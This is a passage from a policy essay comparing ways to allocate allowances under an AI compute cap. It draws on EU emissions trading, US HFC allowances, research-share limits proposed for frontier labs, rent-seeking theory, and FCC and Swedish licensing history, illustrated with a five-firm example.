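Suppose the compute authority keeps 10 of the 100 units in a reserve and grandfathers the other 90. The factor falls to 0.45. The result depends on who gets the reserve:

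| Who gets the reserve | Total without resale ($ million) |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 500 |
| E gets all 10 units | 470 |
| D gets all 10 units to expand | 540 |

D makes excellent use of the reserve and E wastes it. If E could resell its 10 units, it would sell them for $40 million without running any chips. Someone has to judge which applicants are genuine, so a grandfathering scheme with a reserve includes a small amount of administrative assignment. The authority could auction the reserve instead, but D might lose, because E has as much cash as D and A has more than both.

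Most European governments also took allowances away from plants that closed. This gave owners a reason to keep inefficient plants running to keep the free allowances, though it seems fair not to give allowances to a plant that produces nothing. *A Ten-Year Rule to guide the allocation of EU emission allowances* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2007) found that the treatment of closures and new entrants conflicted with the EU's own guidance, which discouraged rules that reward one way of cutting emissions over another. The American sulphur dioxide programme let owners keep the allowances of plants they closed, so they did not have this reason to keep plants open.

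A similar rule for compute would probably be popular, since few people would want A to earn $140 million by selling allowances for machines it had switched off. But suppose A lost future allowances for every unit it didn't use itself. A earns $4 million from using a unit and would get the same amount for selling it, so losing next year's allowance would be enough to stop the sale. The total would fall from $575 million back to $500 million. The authority has to choose between letting incumbents profit from selling allowances for old machines and giving them a reason to keep those machines running.

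### Refrigerant allowances in the United States

The American system for HFCs is a more recent example, and its politics are closer to those a compute cap might face. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85% cut in HFC production and consumption by 2036. The act left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how to divide most of the allowances among companies, but gave priority to six uses, including asthma inhalers, semiconductor manufacturing and some military equipment.

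The EPA gave most of the allowances free to producers and importers. It based each company's share on the average of its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Using the highest years protected companies that had a bad year, and ending the period in 2019 meant that no company could get a larger share by increasing imports after the law passed.

The EPA held back about 3% of the first year's consumption allowances for users it had missed in the priority applications, importers it had not known about, and new entrants. Each new entrant could receive only a small fixed amount, enough to start a business but not to challenge a large producer. When a company transfers allowances, the EPA reduces its allowances by an extra 5% of the amount transferred, because Congress wanted trading to cut the total. This makes resale a little less attractive.

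Companies soon went to court. In 2023, in *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's rules requiring QR-code tracking of cylinders and banning disposable ones, but left the allowance system in place. In 2025, in *IGas Holdings v. EPA*, the same court heard two challenges to the allocation itself. IGas, an importer, argued that the EPA should have counted 2020. Another company, Choice Refrigerants, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally left the agency to decide who got the allowances. The court rejected both arguments, accepting that the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year and holding that Congress had given the agency enough guidance.

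A refrigerant importer sued over one year of baseline data. The choice of year would matter far more in AI because firms' compute grows so quickly. A compute cap would be more likely to survive legal challenges if the legislature wrote the baseline period into the law.

### The case for grandfathering

Governments probably use grandfathering mainly for political reasons. Firms will fight a cap if they expect to pay for allowances, and receiving them free gives firms something to gain by accepting it. Hahn and Stavins thought the independence property appealed to politicians for this reason. If a better cap would never pass, one that starts in 2027 with free allowances may be worth more.

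However, governments can easily give away more allowances than they need to win that consent. *Impacts of alternative emissions allowance allocation methods under a federal cap-and-trade program* (Goulder, Hafstead and Dworsky, 2010) found that giving away fewer than 15% of carbon allowances would generally prevent losses in the most vulnerable American industries. Giving away all of them would in many cases more than double those industries' profits. The share needed to prevent losses in AI would almost certainly be higher, because compute is a much larger part of a lab's costs than carbon is of most manufacturers'. In the five-firm example, which leaves out any rise in the prices customers pay, the firms earn $1,000 million before the cap and only $575 million after it, even with every allowance free.

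A separate argument for free allowances is that they are fair to past investors. A firm that legally built a data centre had no warning that it would have to switch off half of it. But this argument only justifies compensation for existing buildings and chips. Since chips wear out, the authority could give all the allowances free in the first year and auction another fifth of them each year after that. At $4 million a unit, the firms would receive allowances worth $1,200 million in total before the free allocation ended in the sixth year. Firms that rent compute under long contracts have a similar claim, and a government would have to decide whether to compensate the owner or the renter.

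In *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management* (2011), the fisheries economists Anderson, Arnason and Libecap argue that a fishery's value depends on people who find the fish, invest in better methods and cooperate to protect the stock, so an auction does not simply give a fixed prize to whoever values it most. If fishers expect the government to auction off whatever they build up, they will invest less. Grandfathering raises their expected return, lets them raise capital more cheaply, and gives them a common interest in looking after the fishery.

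Part of this argument carries over to compute. A lab with long-lasting allowances would have a reason to report rivals that used hidden compute, because hidden compute would lower the price of its allowances. A lab that buys its allowances each year would have much less reason to do so. The rest of the argument is weaker, because fishermen who leave fish in the sea have more to catch later, whereas labs cannot increase the number of allowances under a fixed cap, however careful they are. If investors learn that governments reward past use, they may also build data centres too early in the hope of a larger share of the next cap.

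Grandfathered rights can also become harder to defend over time. Iceland gave boats fishing quotas based on their catches in the early 1980s, and owners could later sell or lease them. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen who had no quota and would have had to pay others for one. The committee accepted that basing quotas on past catches could be reasonable as a temporary measure, but not that the original recipients should keep them permanently. Its decision is also a reason to give free allocations an end date.

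### Limits on the share a lab spends on research

Some proposals for slowing AI involve no allowances and only limit how each firm divides its own compute. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at around 5% while auditors learned how to enforce it.

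The 15% limit that Larsen and Dean modelled in November applies directly to capabilities research. Their illustrative company spends 64% of its compute on this research and 19% on serving customers. In a version where the research share is cut to about 19%, 51% goes to serving customers.

An equal percentage looks a lot like grandfathering. Under a limit of *s*, each firm's compute for research is

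*s × the firm's total compute*

which has the same form as a reduction factor times a baseline. With Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, a 15% limit would allow OpenAI about 261,000 H100-equivalents for research, Google DeepMind 237,000, Anthropic 179,000, Meta 149,000 and SpaceXAI 92,000. The order is the same as for total compute, and OpenAI has 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI in both cases. Critics quoted by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, fear that a slowdown could consolidate the power of the frontier labs just as others try to catch up.

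Allocating compute by past use has political appeal. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes limits on inputs such as compute as "easy to measure and easy to agree to", although he thinks firms could game them fairly easily. Lifland and colleagues say that if every company gets the same percentage of its past use, a government can't use that percentage to punish a company it dislikes. A firm might still bribe officials to overlook forbidden research, but that would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about how risky its models are.

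The comparison with grandfathering is weaker than it first appears. Equal percentages preserve the order of firms by total compute, but firms use different shares of their compute for research. At OpenAI, research took about half of the compute in 2025. At Anthropic it took about 60%, based on figures that Epoch AI took from press reports, which put that year's spending at $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. If those shares applied to the December estimates, OpenAI had about 21% more research compute than Anthropic. Under a 15% limit, it would have 46% more.

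The effect on progress would be smaller, because research also depends on people. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the two labs had equal research labour, OpenAI's software would improve about 9% faster than Anthropic's before the limit and 19% faster after it. AI systems do some of that labour and need compute to do it, so the true difference could be larger.

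A minimum share of compute for customers restricts labs with few customers even more. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research and only $9 million on compute for customers. An American law wouldn't cover Z.ai, but a young American lab might have similar spending. With a 70% minimum and no new customers, such a lab could use only about $13 million of compute in total, and the remaining 5% would leave it $0.6 million for capabilities research. Its research compute would fall by a factor of nearly 300, compared with about 21 for Anthropic on its 2025 figures. The lab could cut its prices to attract users, but it would be competing with every other company that had to do the same.

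Companies with a large audience have less to fear. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht says cynics would expect this from a company better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

A percentage limit resembles grandfathering less over time, because a grandfathered share depends on past compute, whereas a percentage limit depends on present compute, which a firm can increase. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing 3x per year. If compute grew at the same rates as spending, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in total compute about 16 months after the December 2025 estimates, and a percentage limit would let it overtake in research compute as well. If allowances were based on 2025 compute, Anthropic would stay at 68%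 of OpenAI's level unless it bought more allowances from others.

Newcomers with money also do better under a percentage limit than under grandfathering. If E built a data centre with 20 units of compute, a 15% limit would let it use 3 for research. But D would need 200 units to do 30 units of research, and would have to find another use for the remaining 170. A percentage limit therefore protects incumbents mostly at the start, and later favours firms that can buy a lot of compute and find customers for it.

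A firm's allowance depends on whose compute counts. If Google could count all of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents it owned at the end of 2025, including chips that select advertisements or serve cloud customers, a 15% limit would allow it 750,000 for research, about three times OpenAI's amount. If only DeepMind's own compute counted, Google would get less than OpenAI. Under the wider definition, a limit that treated firms alike in principle would still favour conglomerates.

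The published safety research in Lifland and colleagues' proposal would instead help followers. They assume that safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capabilities research, and they want auditors to ensure that companies publish such improvements. Across the five labs, 5% is about 306,000 H100-equivalents. If everyone could use all the results, OpenAI would benefit from these plus its own 87,000, and SpaceXAI from these plus its own 31,000. OpenAI's advantage would shrink from 2.8 times to less than 1.2 times. This is an upper limit on the effect, since labs would repeat each other's work and try not to give away useful secrets, but publication could plausibly help followers more than the equal percentages hurt them.

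The source of the safety compute also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the paper's baseline, doing this early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. If the numbers are roughly right, a government could get much of the safety benefit without changing how much research compute each lab has.

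A government that wanted to avoid protecting the leaders could limit each company to the same absolute amount of research. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes a cap on each company's total research compute, with a rising tax below it. Suppose each of the five firms now spends half its compute on research, and the government wants to halve the total:

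| Firm | Research now (units) | Limit of 25% of own compute | Limit of 15 units per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The absolute limit doesn't affect C or D, and D could triple its research before reaching it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) includes the option of freezing the capability of the models that labs may use for AI research. This would similarly hold back the leaders first.

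However, more labs would then reach the frontier, which felipecalerof admits is worse for some types of risk. An absolute limit also gives A a reason to split into several companies, each with its own 15 units. A percentage limit instead encourages a research lab to merge with a company that has plenty of customers.

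## Free allowances based on output and efficiency

Benchmarking gives a firm free allowances based on its output, whereas grandfathering bases them on the compute it used in the past. The authority multiplies the firm's output by a standard amount of compute per unit. Two firms with the same output therefore get the same number of allowances, and the more efficient one has some left to sell. The EU has used this method for factories since 2013, and Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a version for AI in *AI Cap-and-Trade*.

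### How Europe calculates free allowances

A factory in the EU ETS receives

*benchmark × activity level × leakage factor × correction factor*

The benchmark is the number of allowances per tonne of product, and the activity level is the number of tonnes the factory makes. The leakage factor depends on how likely the industry is to move abroad, and the correction factor keeps the total number of free allowances within a limit.

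According to López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, the EU has 52 benchmarks for products such as ammonia and soda ash. Each is based on the average emissions per tonne of the most efficient tenth of plants. Where no product benchmark is feasible, the EU uses one of two "fallback" benchmarks, which give allowances for each terajoule of heat or fuel a plant uses. These reward plants for using cleaner energy but not for using less of it.

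The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the benchmarks for 2026–30. For cement clinker, the original benchmark, based on 2007–08, was 0.766 allowances per tonne. By 2021–22 the best tenth of plants had cut their emissions to 0.689 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of clinker, about 10% below that benchmark. The Commission assumed the same yearly progress until 2027–28, for a total cut of about 14% over 20 years, and set the new benchmark at 0.656. A plant that makes a million tonnes a year can claim 656,000 free allowances. If it emits as much per tonne as the best tenth did in 2021–22, it has to buy another 33,000.

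Other industries have much more generous benchmarks because the law limits the cut over those 20 years to 50%. The best newsprint mills emit 0.018 tonnes per tonne of paper, but their benchmark is 0.149, so they can claim about eight times as many allowances as they need. A similar limit would lower benchmarks far too slowly for AI, where new chips can halve the electricity used per operation in a few years.

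Since 2021, a plant's activity level and free allowances have changed when its average output over two years moves at least 15% from the level originally used. Before 2021, the allowances changed only when the plant's capacity changed significantly.

The leakage factor is 1 for industries on the EU's carbon leakage list, which the Commission draws up based on how much each industry emits and trades. For most others it was 0.3 and is falling to zero by 2030. The list covers products as specific as concentrated tomato purée. In a 2020 special report, the European Court of Auditors concluded that free allocation needed better targeting. Industries responsible for more than 90% of industrial emissions counted as at risk, and the EU gave too little weight to whether firms could pass their carbon costs on to customers. Firms that can do so have less reason to move abroad, and free allowances mostly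 give them a windfall profit.

The EU uses a correction factor to limit the total number of free allowances, because under benchmarks alone factories could claim more by producing more. The EU has to auction 57% of all allowances, and if factories' claims exceed what is left, it cuts every claim by the same percentage. Factories received 94% of their claims in 2013, 78% in 2020, and 100% from 2021 to 2025. The most efficient tenth of plants are now exempt from these cuts.

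### The border charge and the reforms of 2026

Free allowances are supposed to stop factories from moving to countries with no carbon price. Since 2026, the EU has also charged for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, including cement, steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen. As it phases in this carbon border charge, the EU is phasing out free allowances for the same goods. Under current law, producers keep 97.5% of them in 2026, 51.5% in 2030 and none from 2034. The cement plant in the earlier calculation would get about 640,000 allowances in 2026 and 338,000 in 2030 for the same output.

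Governments and companies strongly contested the new benchmarks. López Hernández reports that free allocation in 2026 would fall by more than 16% on average compared with 2021, and both fallback benchmarks by 34%. Free allowances would still cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to Argus' *EU consults on ETS benchmark values for 2026-30* (2026). Italy and four other countries asked for a freeze, while France, Germany, Spain and Estonia objected to the fallback benchmarks. In its response, *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026), Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that supported the update, complained of "continuous attacks" on a rules-based process.

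The attacks worked fairly well. Member states approved the benchmarks in June 2026 after the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances (Makuch, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*, 2026). In July the Commission proposed around 80 million extra allowances for plants that use the fallback benchmarks, which it valued at €6 billion, or about €75 each (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026). By November, negotiators for the member states and the Parliament had provisionally agreed on about 121 million (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026), which would be worth about €9 billion at the same price.

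A broader reform, also proposed in July, would continue benchmarking after 2030 and delay the end of free allowances for goods under the border charge until 2038. From 2031, factories would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. Clean Air Task Force's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) points out a weakness in this condition. A factory would get 80% of its allowances once officials approved its investment plan. If it then didn't invest, it would lose the remaining 20% but would have to return the 80% only if it moved outside the EU.

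In December the European Parliament's environment committee backed a stricter version that would cut the share factories receive for a plan alone from 95% in 2031 to zero by 2040. According to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026), the committee also wants top performers to get 10% more free allowances and the Commission to assess whether the carbon market should include data centres. The Parliament and member states hope to agree on the reform in early 2027.

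Companies lobby over free allowances because the allowances are worth so much. The Commission estimates that since 2013 the EU has given away allowances worth around €255 billion, almost as much as the €270 billion it has raised from the carbon market.

### Benchmarking the five firms

To apply the EU's formula to the five firms, suppose the authority can measure AI services in a common unit, and each unit of service earns $1 million. A, the conglomerate, then produces 4 units of service from each unit of compute, while D, the start-up, produces 9. The authority uses D's efficiency as the benchmark, so a firm can claim one-ninth of a unit of compute for each unit of service it produces. The claims total 111 units, so the authority multiplies them by a correction factor of 0.9 to meet the cap of 100.

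| Firm | Service before the cap | Claim (units of compute) | Free allowance | Under grandfathering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 44.4 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 360 | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| C | 150 | 16.7 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 90 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without resale, benchmarking produces a total value of $532 million, compared with $500 million under grandfathering. If the firms can trade but not borrow, B, C and D again spend all their cash on 35 of A's units at $4 million each. The total then rises to $607 million, compared with $575 million under grandfathering. Benchmarking produces more value because it gives fewer units to the least efficient large user. Like grandfathering, it gives nothing to a newcomer and raises no public revenue.

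These totals assume that selling a unit doesn't affect later allocations. Suppose next year's free allowances depend on this year's output. If A sells a unit to B, A's share of the industry's output falls from 30.1% to 29.2%, so it loses about 0.9 allowances next year. If A expects those to be worth $4 million each, it will want about $7.4 million for the unit instead of $4 million. B, C and D could then afford only about 19 units between them. Keeping the activity level up to date gives growing firms more free allowances but discourages inefficient firms from selling.

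### A proposal for AI inference

Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies and academics. Their proposal covers only inference, because they think a cap on all AI development would damage research. Most proposals for pacing AI would instead limit research and leave services to customers unrestricted.

Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances for the electricity that their inference uses. They could trade these or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using more than they held. Bornstein and Bedi reject auctions because they fear "AI leakage", in which companies move abroad to avoid paying. They also reject equal shares, which would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn some away. Company *i* would receive

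*Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ*

allowances, where *O* is its output, *B* is the benchmark and *C* is an "assistance factor" that officials set for each company. Output means the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is a standard amount of electricity per operation. If the company actually uses *E* of electricity per operation, its allowances cover *F = A/E* operations.

The paper then models how many operations a company would choose to perform. Call this number *x*. More operations give better results, but with diminishing returns, so the model gives the company a loss of 1/*xᵏ*, where *k* is a positive constant. Each operation also costs *a*. Without any scheme, the company adds operations until the benefit of one more, *k/xᵏ⁺¹*, has fallen to *a*. This gives

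x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the scheme, the company can buy or sell the allowance for one operation at a price *b*. Each operation now costs *a* to run and uses up an allowance worth *b*, so the company stops earlier:

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

For example, if *k* is 1, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.03, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme and 5 with it. The number of free allowances, *F*, doesn't appear in the result, so the independence property holds here too.

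### Where the theorem fails

The proof is correct if *F* is a fixed number. But the proposal measures output in operations, so a company that performs more operations gets more allowances. Substituting the formula for *A* gives

*F = (B × C/E) × x = sx*

where *s* is the fraction of an allowance that each operation earns back. An operation uses an allowance worth *b* but returns one worth *sb*, so its net cost is *a + b(1 − s)*. The company then chooses

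x* = (k/(a+b(1−s)))^(1/(k+1))

With the same numbers as before, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Fraction of an allowance earned back (*s*) | Operations performed |
|---|---|
| 0 (the theorem's assumption) | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 1.2 | 15.8 |
| 4/3 or more | no limit |

A company that matches the benchmark and has an assistance factor of 1 has *s* = 1. Each operation earns it as much allowance as the operation uses, so it performs as many operations as it would without the scheme. A company that beats the benchmark has *s* above 1 and performs more operations than it would without the scheme. Once *s* reaches 1 + *a/b*, the allowance earned from an operation covers the cost of performing it, and in the model the company never has a reason to stop.

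The market price wouldn't restore the limit by itself. With assistance factors of 1 and no saved allowances, supply matches demand whenever the industry's average electricity use per operation equals the benchmark, whatever the total number of operations. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they say will reduce the total number of operations. But if *B* and *E* both fall by half, *s* doesn't change. The scheme wouldn't work as a compute cap, but it could work as an efficiency standard because it still rewards a company for using less electricity per operation.

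The EU prevents this in its own market by limiting the total. A compute authority could do the same by dividing a fixed number of allowances among firms in proportion to their use. Suppose five identical companies share 25 allowances. If one company runs one more operation, it gains about 0.8 of an allowance from its rivals. Total use can't exceed 25, but each company still wants a larger share, so the price of an allowance has to rise from 0.03 to 0.15 before the companies are content with 5 operations each. With fifty companies, it would have to reach 1.5. The higher price would hardly affect existing companies, because they would get their allowances free, but a newcomer that had to buy its first allowances would pay it in full.

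Basing allowances on past output delays the reward, which weakens the incentive somewhat. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year average as a possible model. If each year's allowances depended on the average of the two years before, and companies discounted the future by 10% a year, an operation with *s* = 1 would earn back the equivalent of 0.87 of an allowance. The company would then perform 8.5 operations, which is much closer to 10 than to 5. The EU's 15% threshold would remove the reward for small increases but create a large one for reaching the threshold. A company whose output had risen by 14% would have a strong reason to reach 15%, perhaps by running pointless jobs.

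Only a permanently fixed activity level reduces *s* to zero. An authority could combine this with a fixed total and use benchmarks only once, to set the initial shares. That would keep the incentive to be efficient and restore the theorem's result, but growing firms would have to buy all their extra allowances.

### Which firms would gain

Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowances to large, inefficient ones. But the paper doesn't compare the efficiency of small and large companies, and the electricity used per operation depends a good deal on the chips. A start-up that rents older chips would probably do worse than a conglomerate that has just bought new ones.

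The formula also does little to reward better algorithms. The paper praises DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that nearly matched leading models at much lower cost, partly by designing models that need fewer operations. Suppose a company with *s* = 1.2 performs 100 operations, receives 120 allowances and sells 20. If it learns to serve the same customers with 50 operations, it receives 60 allowances and sells only 10. It saves on electricity but earns less from selling allowances. Counting operations as output is similar to the EU's fallback benchmarks, which count the energy a plant uses.

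A product benchmark would avoid this problem, but AI has no standard unit of output like a tonne of cement. If the authority counted words, companies would write longer answers, and a cheap model's words would count as much as an expensive model's. Revenue would be easier to audit, but a company could then get more compute by raising its prices. Separate benchmarks for coding, medical advice and video might be fairer, but companies would lobby over each one.

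Even a purely technical benchmark leaves room for mistakes or influence. Bornstein and Bedi put the H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers at 133.8 trillion operations a second, but the circuits that AI models mainly use can perform 989 trillion. A benchmark calculated from the lower figure would allow more than seven times as much electricity per operation as one calculated from the higher.

Companies with political influence would probably gain most from the assistance factor. Officials could raise it to reward clean energy or discourage a company from leaving, and lower it to punish past violations or "monopolistic actions". In the five-firm example, suppose A threatens to move abroad and officials raise its factor from 1 to 1.25. Under the fixed total, A's free allowance rises from 40 units to 45.5, a gain worth about $22 million a year, and B, C and D lose the same number of units between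 them. The EU's leakage factor treats every firm in an industry alike, but a factor that officials set company by company could undo whatever the benchmark had achieved.

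## Assignment by officials

Officials who assign compute can consider things that can't be learned from a bid or a usage log, such as how well a lab guards its models. But this gives every applicant a reason to lobby them, and a firm can lobby well even if it does poorly on the things the officials are meant to judge.

Administrative assignment takes several forms. In a comparative hearing, rival applicants argue their cases before the authority, which picks the applicant it thinks will serve the public best. In a scored contest, officials award points for criteria they published in advance. Under first come, first served, officials only check that applicants qualify and approve them in the order they applied. With a discretionary licence, officials decide each application separately and may not have to explain much, which is roughly how governments license exports of AI chips.

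### What a well-informed official could do

An official who knew what each of the five firms could earn would choose the best allocation, worth $680 million. The firms wouldn't have to pay for their units, so the lack of cash that limited the auction to $475 million wouldn't matter.

An official could allocate compute better than a perfect market if firms' earnings didn't reflect the public benefit. Suppose each unit that B (the leading lab) uses earns it $6 million but does $3 million of harm to other people, perhaps because criminals misuse its models. If no firm were short of cash, an auction would still give B 60 units, and the firms' total earnings minus the harm would be $500 million. An official who knew about the harm would give 30 units to D (the start-up), 30 to C (the smaller lab) and 40 to A (the conglomerate), raising that total to $580 million. A tax of $3 million on each unit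 B used would make an auction produce the same allocation, but someone would have to measure the harm to set the tax.

A government may also have national security reasons to keep compute away from a firm that spies could easily steal from, or to reserve some for defence. Bids contain no information about a firm's security or about defence needs.

But officials learn most of what they know from the applicants, and E, the well-connected newcomer, can promise as much as D. Suppose the officials can't tell who is right, don't want to offend anyone important, and settle on this:

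| Firm | Units assigned | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 160 |
| B | 25 | 150 |
| C | 10 | 50 |
| D | 5 | 45 |
| E | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 445 |

The officials' most expensive mistake is giving 20 units to E. If D had received them, the total would have been $585 million instead of $445 million. Even with that mistake, the total is only a little below the auction's $475 million, and moving five units from E to D would raise it above the auction's. Officials therefore don't need to be especially wise to match an auction among firms that can't borrow, although the auction also raises $400 million for the public.

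Resale would undo part of the damage. If nobody could borrow, B, C and D would spend their cash on 35 more units at $4 million each, and the total would rise to $560 million. But E would collect $80 million for allowances it received free and never used.

### Spending to win officials over

E would spend up to $40 million to win its 20 units, because that is what it would earn by using them. If it could resell them at $4 million each, it would spend up to $80 million. *The Effects of Rent Seeking* (Hanley and MacKenzie, 2010) cites two theoretical studies of such contests, which found that applicants tend to put in more effort when winners can trade the prize afterwards.

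Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to win a valuable right without producing anything. Gordon Tullock compared it to theft in 1967. A burglary only moves money from one person to another, but the burglar's tools and the neighbours' new locks use up resources. Anne Krueger gave rent-seeking its name in a 1974 article on import licences, which she estimated were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. She also noted that when officials assigned licences by factory capacity, firms built capacity they didn't need.

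Tullock later proposed a formula for how much applicants spend. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its chance of winning is

*x / (x + R)*

For a prize worth *V*, the firm's expected profit is *Vx/(x + R) − x*. It keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VR/(x + R)² = 1*. If *n* identical firms compete, each therefore spends *V(n − 1)/n²*, and together they spend

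*V(n − 1)/n*

For 20 units with a total resale value of $80 million, two identical applicants would spend $40 million in total competing for them, and five would spend $64 million. The winner of an auction also gives up much of the prize's value, but the public receives the money. In a rent-seeking contest, most of the money goes to lawyers, consultants and dinners. Some lobbying does give officials useful information, so not all of the spending is wasted.

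Connections make lobbying cheaper. Rode (2014), in *Essays in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics and Econometrics*, extends Tullock's formula to firms that pay different prices for influence. If *k* firms lobby and firm *i* pays *cᵢ* for each unit of influence, its share of the contested allowances is

*1 − (k − 1)cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₖ)*

Suppose firm E pays $1 for influence that costs firm D $2. If only these two lobby, E gets two-thirds of the allowances. If a third firm with connections as good as E's also lobbies, D does best not to lobby and gets no allowances.

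That calculation assumes that an allowance is worth the same to everyone, as it would be with resale. Without resale, D has more reason to lobby than E, since 20 units would earn D $180 million and E only $40 million. D would spend all its $20 million, E would spend $10 million, and each would have an even chance of winning all 20 units. So a firm that can make good use of compute has some advantage in a lobbying contest, but a lack of cash hurts it, as it would in an auction.

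Real firms seem to spend much less on politics than these formulas predict. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is partly because a firm may suffer if it supports the losing party.

### Hearings for American broadcasters

American regulators used comparative hearings to award licences from 1927 to 1981, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). The law required them to serve the public interest but barely defined it. In 1965 the FCC listed its main criteria, including applicants' other media holdings, their programme plans, their past record, and whether the owners would run the station themselves. It didn't give these criteria fixed weights, so if one applicant had better programmes and another owned fewer newspapers, the commissioners could justify choosing either.

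The FCC kept using hearings for new broadcasting stations after it had adopted other methods for other licenses. In 1993, in *Bechtel v. FCC*, a federal appeals court struck down the preference for owners who ran their own stations. After 28 years of applying the preference, the FCC had no evidence that these owners served their audiences better.

The hearings were also slow. The first hearings for mobile-phone licences, in the 1980s, took about two years on average, and a fight over one television channel in Boston lasted from the 1950s until 1972. The Boston case took that long partly because the original winner's president had lunched privately with the FCC's chairman while the application was pending. In 1958 another commissioner, Richard Mack, resigned after a congressional inquiry revealed payments to him from a lawyer linked to the winner of a Miami channel.

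The best-known story of influence involves Lyndon Johnson. In 1943, when he was a congressman, his wife, Lady Bird, bought KTBC, a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500. The FCC approved the purchase quickly, although it had kept another group that wanted to buy the station waiting. Within months it let the station broadcast at all hours on a better frequency. From 1952 the family also owned Austin's only television station, which had no competitor for more than a decade. The business made the Johnsons rich. Johnson denied using any influence, and nobody has proved that he asked for a favour. He may not have needed to, since the commissioners knew whose wife was applying and Congress controlled their budget. The FCC's power to approve a sale or improve a licence was enough to make the station far more valuable, without the Johnsons having to win a comparative hearing.

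Ronald Coase attacked the whole system in 1959, in *The Federal Communications Commission*. The usual defence was that frequencies are scarce, so the government has to choose who uses them. Coase replied that land and labour are scarce too, and that prices allocate them without an official judging who deserves them. An agency can't know firms' costs and customers as well as the firms do, and it gives the winners something valuable for nothing. As *Negotiation result in context* explains, Coase was willing to let the government either auction the rights or give them away, as long as their owners could trade them. His better-known argument about ranchers and farmers grew out of this article.

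Communications experts mocked Ronald Coase's proposal to sell rights to radio spectrum, as Hazlett, Porter and Smith recount in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*. When Coase presented it to the FCC, one commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. The FCC held its first spectrum auction 35 years later.

Coase may have been unfair to the legislators who designed the system. Moss and Fein (2003) argue in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that Congress understood the case for private ownership in the 1920s and rejected it for fear that a few companies would control political debate. Many people have the same fear about AI. It is a serious reason to involve officials, although the Johnson case suggests that officials can create local monopolies as well as prevent them.

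### Sweden's contest for 3G licences

Sweden tried to leave its officials much less room for favouritism when it awarded four 3G licences in 2000. Auctions had some supporters, but the law capped licence fees at the regulator's administrative costs, according to Ericsson's *Historic highs*. The regulator held a scored contest instead, and ten applicants each paid about $10,000 to enter.

The contest had two stages, as Hultén, Andersson and Valiente describe in *3G Mobile Policy*. Officials first checked whether each applicant had the money, technology, business plan and expertise to build the network it proposed. Applicants that passed then received one point for every 10,000 people and one for every 30 square kilometres they promised to cover, with a limit on the points for area. Applicants could work out their scores before they applied.

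Telia, which had about half of Sweden's mobile customers, astonished the industry by failing the first stage. The regulator decided that Telia's 4,100 planned base stations were too few and that connections in much of the country would be too slow for the services in Telia's own business plan. The Swedish government still owned 70% of Telia, according to The Irish Times' *'Surprise' as Telia misses out on award of licence*. The decision is good evidence that officials can turn down even a very well-connected incumbent.

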